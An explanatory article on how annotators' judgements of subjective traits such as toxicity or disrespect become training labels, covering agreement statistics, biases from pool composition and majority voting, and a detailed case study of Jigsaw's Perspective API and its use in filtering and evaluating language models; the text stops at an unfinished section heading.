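# How annotators' judgements of subjective traits pass into the models trained on them

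## From a contested trait to a training label

In supervised machine learning, a program learns from examples that come with the answer attached. A spam filter, for instance, learns from emails that people have already sorted into spam and ordinary mail. The answers are called labels, and the people who supply them are called annotators. The finished program, called a model, then predicts labels for material that no annotator has looked at. Developers usually test the model by holding back part of the labelled data and counting how often its predictions match the annotators' labels.

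Some labels record a fact that anyone could check, such as whether a photograph contains a bicycle. Many others record a less tangible trait, such as whether a comment is toxic, a police officer spoke to a driver with respect, or a chatbot's reply was helpful. Social scientists call such a trait a construct. Nobody can observe a construct directly, so somebody has to define it and then infer it from what people can observe.

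Suppose a newspaper wants software that flags disrespectful comments under its articles. It takes 10,000 old comments, asks five annotators "Is this comment disrespectful?" about each one, keeps the majority's answer, and trains a classifier (a model that sorts items into categories) on the result. One comment tells a city councillor, "With respect, you haven't got a clue." Three annotators see an insult with a polite opening and answer yes, while two see ordinary rough criticism of an elected official and answer no. The newspaper records the majority's yes as a 1 in the training file. The training algorithm then handles that 1 exactly as it would handle a 1 recording that a photo contains a bicycle.

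### Defining, asking, applying, checking

Psychologists and political scientists have long measured contested traits and have developed theory about how to do it. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought that theory to computing. They argued that computer scientists tend to confuse a construct with its operationalisation, the question, scale or rule that produces the numbers. Much of the harm comes from mismatches between the two. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021), which counts language toxicity among these unobservable constructs, gives the simple example of a firm that measures employee quality by past salary and so builds existing gender and racial pay disparities into its measure of quality.

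Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper on evaluating generative AI, divide measurement into four steps: define the concept, build the instrument, apply it, and interrogate the results. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, use the same steps for annotation. In the newspaper's case, every step involves a decision that reasonable people would disagree about.

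In everyday use, "disrespect" covers name-calling, mockery, condescension, swearing, and leaving out somebody's title, so the newspaper must first narrow it to something an annotator can look for. Wallach and colleagues do this for a related case, text that demeans social groups. They pick the groups (women, people over 40, people with disabilities), adopt a definition, and then break it into linguistic patterns an annotator can count, such as likening a group to an animal, an object or a disease. A similar list for disrespect might begin with insults and swear words. That list would flag a reader who swears at the councillor but miss one who patronises her in polished prose, so it already favours one kind of reader over another. It also leaves open whether politicians should have to tolerate more than private citizens, and whether the writer's intention counts or only the target's reaction.

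Wallach and colleagues want the definition written down before anyone builds an instrument, because readers, moderators and councillors can argue with a written definition far more easily than with an aggregation script. Jacobs and Wallach make the same point about fairness metrics, arguing that a dispute about values becomes inaccessible to the people it affects most once somebody has phrased it as mathematics.

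Next the newspaper builds its instrument: a question, an answer scale, guidelines, a group of annotators and a rule for merging their answers. It could hire linguists, who know the patterns of abusive language, or people who often receive abuse online, who know what it is like. Crowdworkers, whom companies hire by the task through online platforms, cost less than either. The amount of text annotators judge at once also matters. One researcher whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed had annotated trial transcripts for gender stereotypes. Her team could not settle whether an exchange full of interruptions should count once or three times, so they enlarged the unit of text, expecting agreement to improve. They could then no longer count repetitions, although an insinuation probably influences a jury more when it is repeated five times than when it is made once.

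Applying the instrument still involves choosing which comments to include and how to show them. If the newspaper samples only comments that readers have reported, its data will reflect what those readers find objectionable. If it shows annotators each comment without the thread above it, friendly teasing and hostility will often look alike.

The last step is checking, where the insult differs from the bicycle because there is no answer key for disrespect. The newspaper can compare its labels with other labels, with expert opinion or with what happens after the software goes live. It must decide which comparisons should count and which mistakes are worse. Wrongly deleting a citizen's criticism of a councillor is an error, and so is leaving up a comment that drives a councillor out of public life, but statistics can't settle how to weigh one against the other.

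### Reliability, validity and Cohen's kappa

Reliability, which is whether repeating a measurement gives the same result, is easily confused with validity, which is whether the measurement captures the construct at all. Jacobs and Wallach summarize the two as "can it be repeated?" and "is it right?", a wording they borrow from political science. If five annotators all treat any swear word as disrespectful, they will agree on almost every comment, so their labels will be highly reliable, but some will be wrong, such as when they flag a reader who swears while thanking a journalist.

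Validity has no single test. Jacobs and Wallach list seven kinds of evidence for it, and three bear directly on the newspaper:

- Content validity concerns coverage: does the question reach condescension as well as insults?
- Discriminant validity concerns contamination. Do the labels track something they should not, such as spelling or political party?
- Consequential validity concerns what happens once people act on the numbers.

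Their example of a measure that fails on several counts is the predicted cost of care, which some American hospital programmes use to select the patients with the greatest needs. Black patients had lower past costs than other patients with the same needs because they had worse access to care. Obermeyer and colleagues examined one such model and found that only 18% of the patients it selected were Black.

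Annotation teams mostly report agreement instead, which costs little to compute. Raw agreement flatters them whenever one answer is much more common than the other, and Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for that:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which two annotators agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance.

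Suppose two annotators read the same 100 comments. Each flags 10 as disrespectful, and they agree on 90. By chance, both would flag a comment 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time and both would pass it 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time, so p_e is 0.82. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. This lower figure reflects how little they agreed on which comments were disrespectful. They both flagged 5, each flagged another 5 alone, and both passed 85, so they agreed on only a third of the 15 comments that either flagged. If each had flagged 50 comments and they had still agreed on 90, kappa would have been 0.8.

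Statisticians call this sensitivity to label frequency the "kappa paradox", and they disagree about how much it matters. One objection, set out in *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model*, is that the formula treats annotators as if they were guessing. If two careful annotators both mark 85 comments as polite because the comments are polite, the formula gives them little credit for agreeing. So a kappa of 0.44 on rare insults is not equivalent to a kappa of 0.44 on evenly balanced data.

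Many researchers in computational linguistics considered data good if its agreement score reached 0.8 and tolerable if it reached 0.67. *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (Reidsma and Carletta, 2008) traced this habit to a remark the methodologist Klaus Krippendorff made in 1980 about a different use of data, correlating two hand-coded variables. His advice applied only if the disagreement was random, a condition that matters much more for machine learning than the threshold does.

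### Where disagreement comes from

Harvey and colleagues reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation teams. They trace bad or conflicting labels to five sources. The examples below apply their definitions to the newspaper's comments.

| Source | What has gone wrong | Example | Suggested remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | The annotator did not follow the instructions | A tired annotator passes an obvious slur | Retrain annotators, give feedback, filter annotators |
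| Ambiguity | The instructions do not settle the answer | The guidelines never mention sarcasm | Improve the instructions, refine the categories |
| Impossibility | The item does not contain enough information | "You would say that", without the comment it answers | Re-process the data or drop the item |
| Subjectivity | The answer depends on values, beliefs or assumptions | Whether mocking a councillor's competence is disrespectful | Improve the instructions, refine the categories |
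| Annotator identity | The annotator is not from the population the team wanted | A worker pastes in a chatbot's answers when the newspaper wanted readers' views | Filter annotators |

The list helps because the wrong remedy can be worse than none. Harvey and colleagues cite research on managers who treated every case of low agreement as annotator error, rejected the work and withheld pay. If the cause was guidelines that didn't cover sarcasm, the next workers will disagree just as much. The list doesn't show how common each source of disagreement is, though, and ten interviews with people in research jobs could not have established that.

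Its entry for subjectivity is also debatable. Tighter instructions would make annotators agree about the councillor, but only because the newspaper had decided the question for them. That may be what the newspaper wants, but a team that wants to know how its readers differ would lose the disagreement it needs to study.

The sources are harder to tell apart in real data than the table suggests. One promising approach is to show an annotator the same comment twice, some weeks apart. Someone with a settled view should give the same label again, while someone who finds the comment ambiguous should be less consistent. Harvey and colleagues recommend such repeat measurements for separating subjectivity from ambiguity. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) had 16 crowdworkers label 50 items from each of four language tasks, including offensive-language detection, and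 then label them again two weeks later. The workers matched their own earlier labels only 74% of the time and each other's labels 67% of the time.

Two trained researchers marked each item as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, but their marks had no significant relation to the patterns of agreement. They also often disagreed with each other, with an agreement score of 0.26 on the offensive-language items. The study was small and used items chosen because earlier annotators had disagreed on them, so the figure for everyday comments is probably higher than 74%. The result still undermines the assumption that each annotator has one stable answer for each item. Few researchers check this assumption. Among more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of computational linguistics, Abercrombie and colleagues found 56 that reported how consistent annotators were with themselves.

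### What averaging removes and what it leaves

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) turns these distinctions into a statistical model. A label depends on the item's true value, the item's difficulty, the annotator's stable tendencies, and momentary noise such as fatigue. For contested traits, the model adds a term that lets the true value differ somewhat between annotators. The paper's examples are similar to items in the newspaper's files. One annotator always finds "You're being ridiculous" offensive and another never does, because they hold different standards. Both waver over "Oh, that's just perfect" because the words alone do not settle whether it is offensive. In another example, two annotators both think sarcasm is offensive, but one regularly fails to notice it in "Whatever you say, boss."

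They tested the model on a dataset of 500 items in which four annotators had judged whether one sentence follows from another, and had later reviewed their own and each other's answers. When the researchers counted any departure from the consensus as an error, items varied more than annotators (standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.30). When they counted only the answers that annotators later rejected as their own mistakes, the order reversed, to 0.05 for items and 1.19 for annotators. In this dataset, then, whether the variation seemed to come from confusing items or from differences between annotators depended on what counted as an error. With only four annotators and one logical task, the study is limited evidence about judgements of disrespect.

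For the question of what reaches a trained model, it helps to split the annotator's stable tendency in two, one part common to the annotator's group and one part personal:

rating = item value + group bias + individual bias + noise

The item value is what the newspaper means to measure, such as the average rating its whole readership would give. Group bias is the difference between the annotator pool's average rating and that value. Individual bias is the difference between one annotator's ratings and their pool's average, and noise is the variation that would appear if the same person rated the comment again on another day.

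Averaging the ratings of n annotators drawn at random from the pool tends to cancel individual biases and noise, since both vary in direction. If their variances are s² and u², the variance of the average is (s² + u²)/n, which falls towards zero as n grows. The group bias is the same in every rating, so averaging does not reduce it.

Suppose a comment's value is 3.0 on a seven-point scale of disrespect, the pool's bias is +0.8, and individual bias and noise each have a standard deviation of 1. The average rating from five annotators then scatters around 3.8 with a standard deviation of 0.63. The standard deviation falls to 0.20 with fifty annotators and 0.06 with five hundred, but the newspaper's estimate is still about 0.8 too high.

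Jacobs and Wallach give the same warning about measuring height. Repeated measurements of a person converge on their true height only if the ruler is unbiased. They contrast this with heights reported on dating websites, which both men and women exaggerate, men more often and by more. A larger sample of these reports would only give a more precise estimate of the exaggerated heights.

Which part of the error shrinks depends on which extra ratings the newspaper buys. Asking the same annotator again reduces only noise. If five people label all 10,000 comments, the newspaper gets 50,000 ratings but only five individual biases, and whatever remains of those biases after averaging affects the whole dataset. The newspaper needs more annotators to reduce that remainder, and they must come from outside the pool to reduce the bias its members share.

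A group bias that is equal for every comment does limited damage. If it raises every score by 0.8, the ranking stays the same, and an editor who knew the size of the shift could raise the threshold to match. A bias that depends on a feature of the comment is a bigger problem. Suppose the pool scores plain comments fairly but adds 0.8 to sarcastic ones, perhaps because its members come from a place where sarcasm is considered ruder. Sarcastic comments in the training data will then score 0.8 higher than equally respectful plain ones. An algorithm that fits these labels as closely as it can will learn to add 0.8 for sarcasm, and will apply that group's standard to every sarcastic comment, including those that the writer's own community would have found funny.

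Nobody can detect the rule from the labels alone, because they contain only the sum of the value and the bias, and any split of that sum fits them equally well. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove a related result in *The Proxy Presumption*, that measures researchers build from text without any labels cannot separate the trait of interest from topic, style and length without outside assumptions. The usual test on held-back labels does not help either, because those labels come from the same pool and contain the same 0.8, so a model that reproduces the bias scores better than one that avoids it.

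Reidsma and Carletta demonstrated this in a simulation, where, unlike with real data, they knew the true labels. They generated 3,000 items, corrupted the labels to imitate a human annotator, trained a neural network on 2,000 of them and tested it on the rest, once against the corrupted labels and once against the true ones. Random corruption had little effect on what the network learned. Its real accuracy was higher than its measured accuracy, since some of its "mistakes" were errors in the test labels. When the simulated annotator instead overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too, and at lower values of kappa its measured accuracy exceeded its real accuracy. With a moderate or strong link between features and labels, this inflation already appeared at kappas that researchers in the field considered tolerable, and with a weak link it could appear above 0.8. The simulation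 had a single feature and a crude form of bias, so the exact thresholds mean little for a modern language model, but the logic does not depend on them.

In *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) used 3,000 real tweets with many annotations each to simulate a population split equally between people quicker and slower to see offence. They then simulated a balanced pool of annotators and pools in which the slower group outnumbered the quicker by two or three to one, and trained a standard text classifier on each pool's labels. The more the two groups differed, the further the classifiers' probabilities were from the population's true rate of taking offence. The F1 score, a common measure based only on the final yes-or-no answers, also fell as the groups grew further apart. But it fell for the balanced pool too and did not differ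 strongly between balanced and skewed pools, so a newspaper comparing pools by F1 alone would have had little reason to suspect the skewed ones.

Duplicating the labels of the under-represented type until both types had the same number corrected the probabilities for offensive language. For hate speech, which was much rarer in the data, the same correction gave no clear improvement across the full set of tweets. The correction also requires knowing which group each annotator belongs to, and it cannot supply the view of a group that is missing from the pool. The simulated bias was roughly the same size for every tweet, so the experiment did not test the more serious case, in which annotators judge most text fairly but are harsh on one variety of it.

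### From a majority to a rule

Most datasets store a single yes or no for each comment instead of an average, and reducing the votes to one label adds its own distortion. Suppose 80% of annotators are strict and flag a sarcastic comment about a councillor with probability 0.8, while the other 20% are lenient and flag it with probability 0.2. An annotator drawn at random flags it with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

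The newspaper draws five annotators independently for each comment and keeps the majority's answer. The chance that at least three of five flag it is

10(0.68)³(0.32)² + 5(0.68)⁴(0.32) + (0.68)⁵ ≈ 0.81

so about 81% of these comments enter the training data as disrespectful. Suppose the classifier cannot tell one such comment from another and has learned this rate correctly. It gives each of them a probability of 0.81, and with the usual threshold of 0.5 it flags every one. "Not disrespectful" made up 32% of the individual judgements, then 19% of the labels, and finally none of the predictions.

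The composition of the pool decides which way this goes:

| Strict share of the pool | One annotator flags | Majority of five flags | Classifier flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.68 | 0.81 | always |
| 51% | 0.506 | 0.51 | always |
| 49% | 0.494 | 0.49 | never |
| 20% | 0.32 | 0.19 | never |

Reversing the pool's majority reverses every decision, and when the pool is almost evenly split, a shift of two percentage points is enough to do this. Real classifiers are less absolute, because real comments differ in many ways and developers can set the threshold elsewhere, but they tend in the same direction. Hiring more annotators strengthens this tendency: with eleven per comment instead of five, the strict pool's majority flags about 90% of comments. Keeping the proportion of votes as a soft label, instead of only the majority label, would preserve the 0.68 in the training data, but a threshold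 of 0.5 would still flag the comment every time.

Ordinary quality control can remove the minority sooner. Many teams drop annotators who often disagree with the majority, assuming they are careless. In the strict pool, a strict annotator matches the final label on about 80% of these comments and a lenient one on about 49%, so dropping anyone below 70% would leave only strict annotators. Agreement between two randomly chosen annotators would then rise from 56% to 68%, which looks like better data, and the majority would flag 94% of the comments.

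The arithmetic doesn't determine whether the newspaper should flag them, because the training file would be the same whether or not the annotators' views matched the readers'. If four readers in five share the strict view, an editor might defend the outcome as what the readership wants. But if most readers are lenient and the strict majority exists only among the people who signed up for annotation work, the classifier enforces a standard that most readers reject.

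## Perspective API and the definition of a toxic comment

A newspaper that would rather not make these decisions itself can use somebody else's. Since 2017 Jigsaw, a unit of Google that works on online harassment, censorship and similar problems, has offered a free service called Perspective API. (An API is an interface through which one program uses another.) The newspaper's software sends Perspective a comment and receives a score between 0 and 1 for toxicity, with further scores for insults, threats, profanity, identity attacks and severe toxicity. The newspaper decides how to use the scores. El País used them to warn commenters about their wording, while other sites used them to sort comments for human moderators. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) puts the service's peak traffic at 500 million requests a day.

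Anyone who relies on the main score adopts Jigsaw's definition of a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and also "likely to make people leave a discussion". In *The fabrics of machine moderation*, Rieder and Skop (2021) trace the second condition to the project's beginnings, when Jigsaw staff met women whom the Gamergate campaign, an organised wave of harassment over video games, had tried to silence. The meeting convinced the staff that abuse makes people give up on conversations. They also cited a Pew survey in which 27% of American internet users had decided against posting something after seeing someone harassed. On this view, moderation protects free expression because people who leave a discussion no longer have a say in it.

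### Whose departure counts

An insult that drives a newcomer out of a thread may not bother a regular, so annotators can't apply the definition until they know whose reaction to consider. Jigsaw's answer varied between documents. Its early toxicity labels were for comments from Wikipedia's "talk pages", where editors discuss articles. *Designing Evaluations of Machine Learning Models for Subjective Inference* (2019) reproduces the annotators' scale, whose toxic end was a comment "very likely to make you leave a discussion". *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017), by Jigsaw researchers Dixon, Li and colleagues, also uses "you". Rieder and Skop found "a user" in the instructions used for Perspective's main toxicity model. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), by Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues, uses "someone".

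| Wording | Must the comment be rude, likely to cause departure, or both? | How likely must departure be? | Who leaves? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Wikipedia scale, toxic end | Both | Very likely | "you" |
| Dixon and colleagues | Both | Likely | "you" |
| Instructions for the main model | Either | Somewhat likely | "a user" |
| Public definition | Both | Likely | "people" |
| Goyal and colleagues | Both | Likely | "someone" |

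Annotators make a different judgement depending on whether they are asked if a comment would make "you", "a user" or "someone" leave. An annotator who shrugs off jokes about wheelchair users can truthfully answer no for "you", but may picture a wheelchair user and answer yes for "a user". "Someone" is looser still, since almost any comment about abortion or immigration could make somebody leave. The annotators who were asked about "you" were also unrepresentative of internet users. Of the roughly 3,500 crowdworkers who labelled the Wikipedia comments for toxicity, 1,862 were between 18 and 30, and only 30 were over 60.

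Leaving the discussion is the only part of the definition that anyone could have observed. A website's operators can check whether a participant stops posting after an insult. Perspective's labels instead record whether crowdworkers expected a comment to make people leave, judging from that comment without the conversation around it.

### Both conditions, or either

The table's third row shows the mismatch that Hartmann and colleagues identified. The public definition requires a toxic comment to be both rude and likely to make people leave. The instructions for annotators described a comment that was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable "or otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave a discussion", so either condition was enough.

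The annotators' instructions cover some comments that the public definition excludes. Few people would expect "With respect, you haven't got a clue" to drive the newspaper's councillor away, so it doesn't meet the public definition, but an annotator who found it rude could label it toxic under the instructions. The instructions also cover a courteous comment that mentions where her children go to school, because it might well make her leave. The public definition excludes that comment because it isn't rude. A client who reads only the public definition would expect a narrower tool than the one trained on the annotators' labels.

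Hartmann and colleagues infer the mismatch from the two texts and do not estimate how many labels it changed. The word "otherwise" also allows a milder reading, in which whoever wrote the instructions assumed that rude comments make people leave. If that were true, the two versions would differ much less in practice.

Some evidence supports the assumption. *Ex Machina* (Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon, 2016), the Wikipedia study from which Perspective grew, cites a survey by the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. In that survey, 54% of people who had experienced online harassment said they took part less in the project where it had happened. Like the Pew figure, this is self-reported, and it concerns harassment, which is usually worse than a rude remark.

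Other evidence suggests the opposite, that toxic content can increase engagement. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing toxic content from people's social media feeds reduced the time they spent there, the amount they read and the number of advertisements they saw. They also cite an observational study in which hostility towards an opposing group was the strongest predictor of shares and retweets on Facebook and Twitter, and another in which toxic conversations on Twitter had larger and deeper reply trees than civil ones.

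These results don't refute the surveys, because a tree of replies contains only the people who stayed. If twenty people join a thread to attack one person and that person leaves, total engagement rises even though the harm that worried Jigsaw has occurred. The experiment does undermine the idea that toxic content repels readers in general. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that the same content repels some readers and engages others, depending on their relationship to it, so whether a comment is likely to make someone leave doesn't depend on the text alone. A workable version of the definition would have to specify the people whose departure matters, such as the target of the comment.

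### Ten crowdworkers per comment

Wulczyn and colleagues began with 63 million talk-page comments and studied personal attacks, a slightly different construct from toxicity. They tried several wordings of their question on 1,000 comments and kept the one on which annotators agreed most, a test of the question's reliability but not its validity.

In a random sample of 37,611 comments, the majority of annotators saw an attack in only 0.9%, too few to train a good classifier. The researchers therefore added 78,126 comments that users had written around the time Wikipedia blocked them for personal attacks. The majority of annotators saw an attack in 16.9% of these.

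At least ten crowdworkers judged each comment. To qualify, workers had to score 70% on a test, which excluded about 2% of them. Agreement was still only 0.45 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance like kappa but can handle many annotators who each see different comments. That is well below the customary threshold of 0.67, though Wulczyn and colleagues noted that other crowdsourced studies of toxic behaviour had similar results.

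"Ex Machina: Personal Attacks Seen at Scale" treated some of the disagreement among annotators as information. It compared models trained on the majority's answer with models trained on soft labels, which record the share of annotators who gave each answer. The soft labels gave better predictions in all four comparisons, even when the test was to predict the majority's verdict. For the best model, they raised the chance of ranking a random attack above a random harmless comment from 95.9% to 96.6%, and the correlation between the model's scores and the share of annotators who saw an attack from 0.59 to 0.68.

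The finished classifier predicted the judgements of other crowdworkers about as well as a panel of three crowdworkers could. This was the right comparison because the researchers wanted to extend the crowd's judgement to all 63 million comments. But the comparison could not show whether all the crowdworkers shared a standard that Wikipedia's editors rejected.

### "I am a gay man"

Early toxicity models trained on Wikipedia comments gave high scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man". Dixon and colleagues traced the problem to an imbalance in the training data, where "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments.

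About 9.6% of the comments in their test sample were toxic. If the training data had the same proportion, the share of comments containing "gay" that were toxic was

(0.03 × 0.096) / 0.005 ≈ 0.58

or roughly six times the average. A model with few examples of the word in friendly use could therefore reduce its errors by treating the word itself as a warning sign.

The way Jigsaw collected the comments probably made this worse. In its dataset, 9.6% of comments were toxic, about ten times the share of attacks in Wulczyn and colleagues' random sample, which suggests that this dataset, too, contained many comments from blocked users. If only 1% of comments had been toxic, and toxic and harmless comments had used "gay" at the same rates as before, the toxic share of comments containing the word would have been about 11% instead of 58%. So a word that Wikipedia's editors mostly used innocently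 could appear mostly in toxic comments in the training data.

The selection of comments created the false association, which would have arisen even if every label had been correct. Better instructions or a more varied group of annotators would therefore not have removed it. In the earlier example of sarcasm, by contrast, the bias came from annotators who applied a harsher standard to one kind of comment.

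Dixon and colleagues instead added harmless text. For the terms with the greatest imbalance, they added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles, until text containing each term was toxic about as often as text in the dataset as a whole. Since toxic comments tended to be short, they also balanced the additions by length. They assumed that published articles were not toxic, and when they checked 1,000 of the passages, they found 99.5% of them harmless.

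To test the repair, they inserted identity terms into templates such as "I am a [term] person, ask me anything" and "I hate all [term]", which produced 77,000 short texts, half of them toxic. They then measured the gap between each term's false-alarm rate and the overall rate. The sum of these gaps fell by 29% after the repair. It rose slightly when they instead added the same number of randomly chosen passages, so extra data alone did not explain the improvement. Accuracy on ordinary comments barely changed.

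The repair took little effort but only partly worked. False alarms still varied from term to term. Dixon and colleagues chose the 51 identity terms by hand, and the method does not help groups whose names they left out, or speech that is recognisable by its grammar or spelling rather than by a single word.

### What a score of 0.9 means

Jigsaw described Perspective's score as the likelihood that a reader would perceive a comment as toxic. A comment scored 0.9 is therefore not necessarily nastier than one scored 0.6. The score may also be unreliable as a likelihood. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* found that only half of its participants agreed when Perspective rated content as 90% likely to be toxic.

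One possible reason is that these participants had different standards from Jigsaw's annotators. Another is that, according to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw adjusted the scores to a dataset in which half of the comments were toxic. If a score of 0.9 is exactly right for such a dataset, toxic comments are nine times as likely as harmless ones to receive it. On a site where only 1% of comments are toxic, the odds that a comment with this score is toxic are then 9 × (1/99), or 1 to 11, which is a probability of about 8%. Few sites will match these assumptions exactly, but the calculation shows why a threshold that suits one collection of text can fail badly on another.

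Perspective also scored languages inconsistently. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study in which an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and the same insult in English scored 0.97, and another in which German text received higher scores than comparable text in other languages. They argue that outsiders could measure such differences but not explain them, because Jigsaw did not document who had annotated the data for the production models. Jigsaw did release the annotators' gender, age group, education and language with the early Wikipedia labels.

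### From comment sections to language models

Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. Of these, 83 tested it as a classifier against other labelled data, 50 used its scores to study online discussion, 61 used them to evaluate language models, and 29 used them to filter text for training such models. The other 18 critiqued the tool. One researcher sorted the papers by hand, and a language model given the same extracts assigned the same type of use to 80% of them. The total is therefore more reliable than the division into types.

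Many of these researchers used the toxicity score to measure something else. Some used it to measure hate speech, which targets people for characteristics such as religion or race, and others used it to measure political incivility. The score can be a very poor substitute for such measures. On tweets by members of the US Congress, Perspective's F1 score against human judgements of incivility did not exceed 0.33 at any threshold.

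A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, first learns by predicting words in an enormous collection of text, a stage called pretraining. Developers can use Perspective to remove toxic passages from this text beforehand. Hartmann and colleagues list Google and DeepMind among the companies that reported doing so, and Cohere as having used a related method. In Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer*, Jigsaw's Lucy Vasserman, a co-author of the paper on identity terms, named OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic among the companies that had used the tool to evaluate their models. She also warned that developers could easily filter too much. People are so often harassed online for being gay or Muslim that a toxicity filter can remove much of the discussion of those identities, leaving a model that may be unable to talk about them.

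Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, measured a closely related problem. They applied four techniques for reducing toxic output to GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. All four relied on Civil Comments, a set of labelled comments published by Jigsaw. One technique trained GPT-2 further on harmless comments. Two steered its word choices as it generated text, and the last generated ten continuations of a text and kept the one that a classifier scored as least toxic.

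The researchers then measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text. They used harmless tweets in what they called White-aligned English, equivalent tweets in African American English, and tweets that mentioned minority identities. One of the steering techniques multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on the White-aligned tweets and by 4.3 on those that mentioned minorities. Before detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high for African American English as for White-aligned English. The other steering technique, at its strongest setting, raised that ratio to almost 400. That ratio is extreme, but the gap widened with the strength of detoxification for all the techniques they measured this way.

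Xu and colleagues also gave the models the first halves of 100 tweets, 50 in each variety of English, and asked crowdworkers to compare the continuations with those of the original GPT-2. The detoxified models were less toxic, but their continuations were generally worse, especially for African American English, where they tended to change the subject. The researchers blamed associations with toxicity in the labelled data, partly because annotators unfamiliar with the dialect mistook it for toxic language and partly because many toxic comments attack minorities.

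Hartmann and colleagues cite Xu and colleagues' study for their claim that filtering pretraining text with Perspective disproportionately removes minority speech. The claim is plausible because a filter that wrongly flags a dialect will delete some of it. But Xu and colleagues altered a model that had already finished pretraining, so their results do not show how much harm filtering the pretraining text would do, or whether the harm would be as great in a much larger model.

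### One tool as teacher, filter and examiner

Perspective could affect a language model at several stages. Researchers used its scores as training labels for new classifiers and for methods of controlling what a model writes. Developers used it to filter pretraining text. To evaluate the resulting models, many used RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings that can lead a model to write toxic text. The standard procedure was to have the model finish each sentence and score the completions with Perspective.

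Hartmann and colleagues call this circular evaluation. It has the same flaw as testing the newspaper's classifier on held-back labels from the same annotators. If Perspective mislabels 100 of a benchmark's 1,000 texts, a classifier that matches all of Perspective's labels, including the mistakes, will score 100%, and one that labels every text correctly will score 90%.

Using Perspective both to filter training text and to score the model's output can similarly hide the damage done by filtering. If Perspective removes harmless dialect from the training text, the model will probably write little dialect, and Perspective will flag little of its output. The toxicity score won't reflect the model's poor understanding of what dialect speakers write to it.

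The circle is not always complete, because a developer can ask people to judge the output, as Xu and colleagues did with their crowdworkers. But they still used Perspective to decide which tweets were harmless enough for their test. If it wrongly flagged some harmless tweets in African American English, the comparison left those tweets out, and the harm may be greater than they measured. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that their account of the circle rests on qualitative evidence. They counted papers that used Perspective at each stage, not models that went through every stage.

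Jigsaw also retrained Perspective over time, without letting users keep an older version or giving them a full record of the changes. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) rescored the sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts with a later version. About 10,000 changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed from non-toxic to toxic, which cut the number labelled toxic by 49%. The newer scores may well have been more accurate, but a developer who compared a new model's score with one published years earlier could have mistaken a change in Perspective for progress in the model.

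The researchers also rescored the saved outputs of 37 models from HELM, a widely used set of benchmarks for language models. The models' toxicity ranking changed, although the outputs were the same.

HELM also generated 5 continuations of each opening, whereas the original procedure generated 25. If each continuation has a 5% chance of being toxic, the chance that at least one is toxic is 23% with 5 continuations and 72% with 25. HELM's default settings could also make a model produce the same continuation five times. HELM then counted the repeated text once but still divided by five, so a model that wrote the same toxic sentence every time had a toxic fraction of one fifth. Two papers' RealToxicityPrompts results could therefore measure different things even if both used Perspective.

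### Openness and closure

Critics know a lot about Perspective's faults partly because Jigsaw published so much about it. Jigsaw released training data, descriptions of its models and advice on thresholds. Its researchers wrote the paper about "I am a gay man", and it later held a public competition to find better solutions. It also released the individual annotators' answers for Civil Comments so that others could study the disagreement lost in a single label, as VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI* describes. Jigsaw advised clients against fully automated moderation and against using the scores to judge a person's character. Rieder and Skop consider this openness exceptional among the moderation tools of large internet companies.

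Hartmann and colleagues accept much of this defence. They warn that the volume of criticism doesn't show Perspective to be worse than closed competitors, which outsiders can't examine in the same way. They also cite a comparison on real-world hate speech in which Perspective performed very poorly but still outperformed classifiers built by academic researchers. That was a good reason for a newspaper to choose Perspective from the available tools, but a much weaker reason for a whole research field to treat its scores as the measure of toxicity.

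Perspective API's last day will be 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. That date had not changed as of early December. Jigsaw says that AI capabilities have evolved and that demand for a standalone tool of this kind has fallen, and it offers no direct help with moving to another service. After the shutdown, researchers will be unable to score new text with Perspective or repeat an old measurement.

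Hartmann and colleagues used Perspective to score 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets between May and August 2026, and published the results to preserve part of the record. Perspective gave them no version number, so they recorded the time of each request. They have asked Jigsaw to release the models and the annotation guidelines, because without them nobody outside the company can establish why the scores differed between groups and languages.

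Jigsaw's definition of toxicity will outlast Perspective API. Detoxify, the most popular open alternative, was trained on data from three Jigsaw competitions, and according to its documentation, it rates profanity as toxic whatever the writer's tone or intent. OpenAI offers a free moderation service, but it can replace the underlying model without changing its name, so researchers could again find that their old scores don't match new ones. Some newer classifiers, such as Llama Guard, take their definition from a written prompt, so each user decides whether toxicity should depend on a comment making people leave a discussion and, if so, which people.

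## Asking whether a rule is broken, or only what is there

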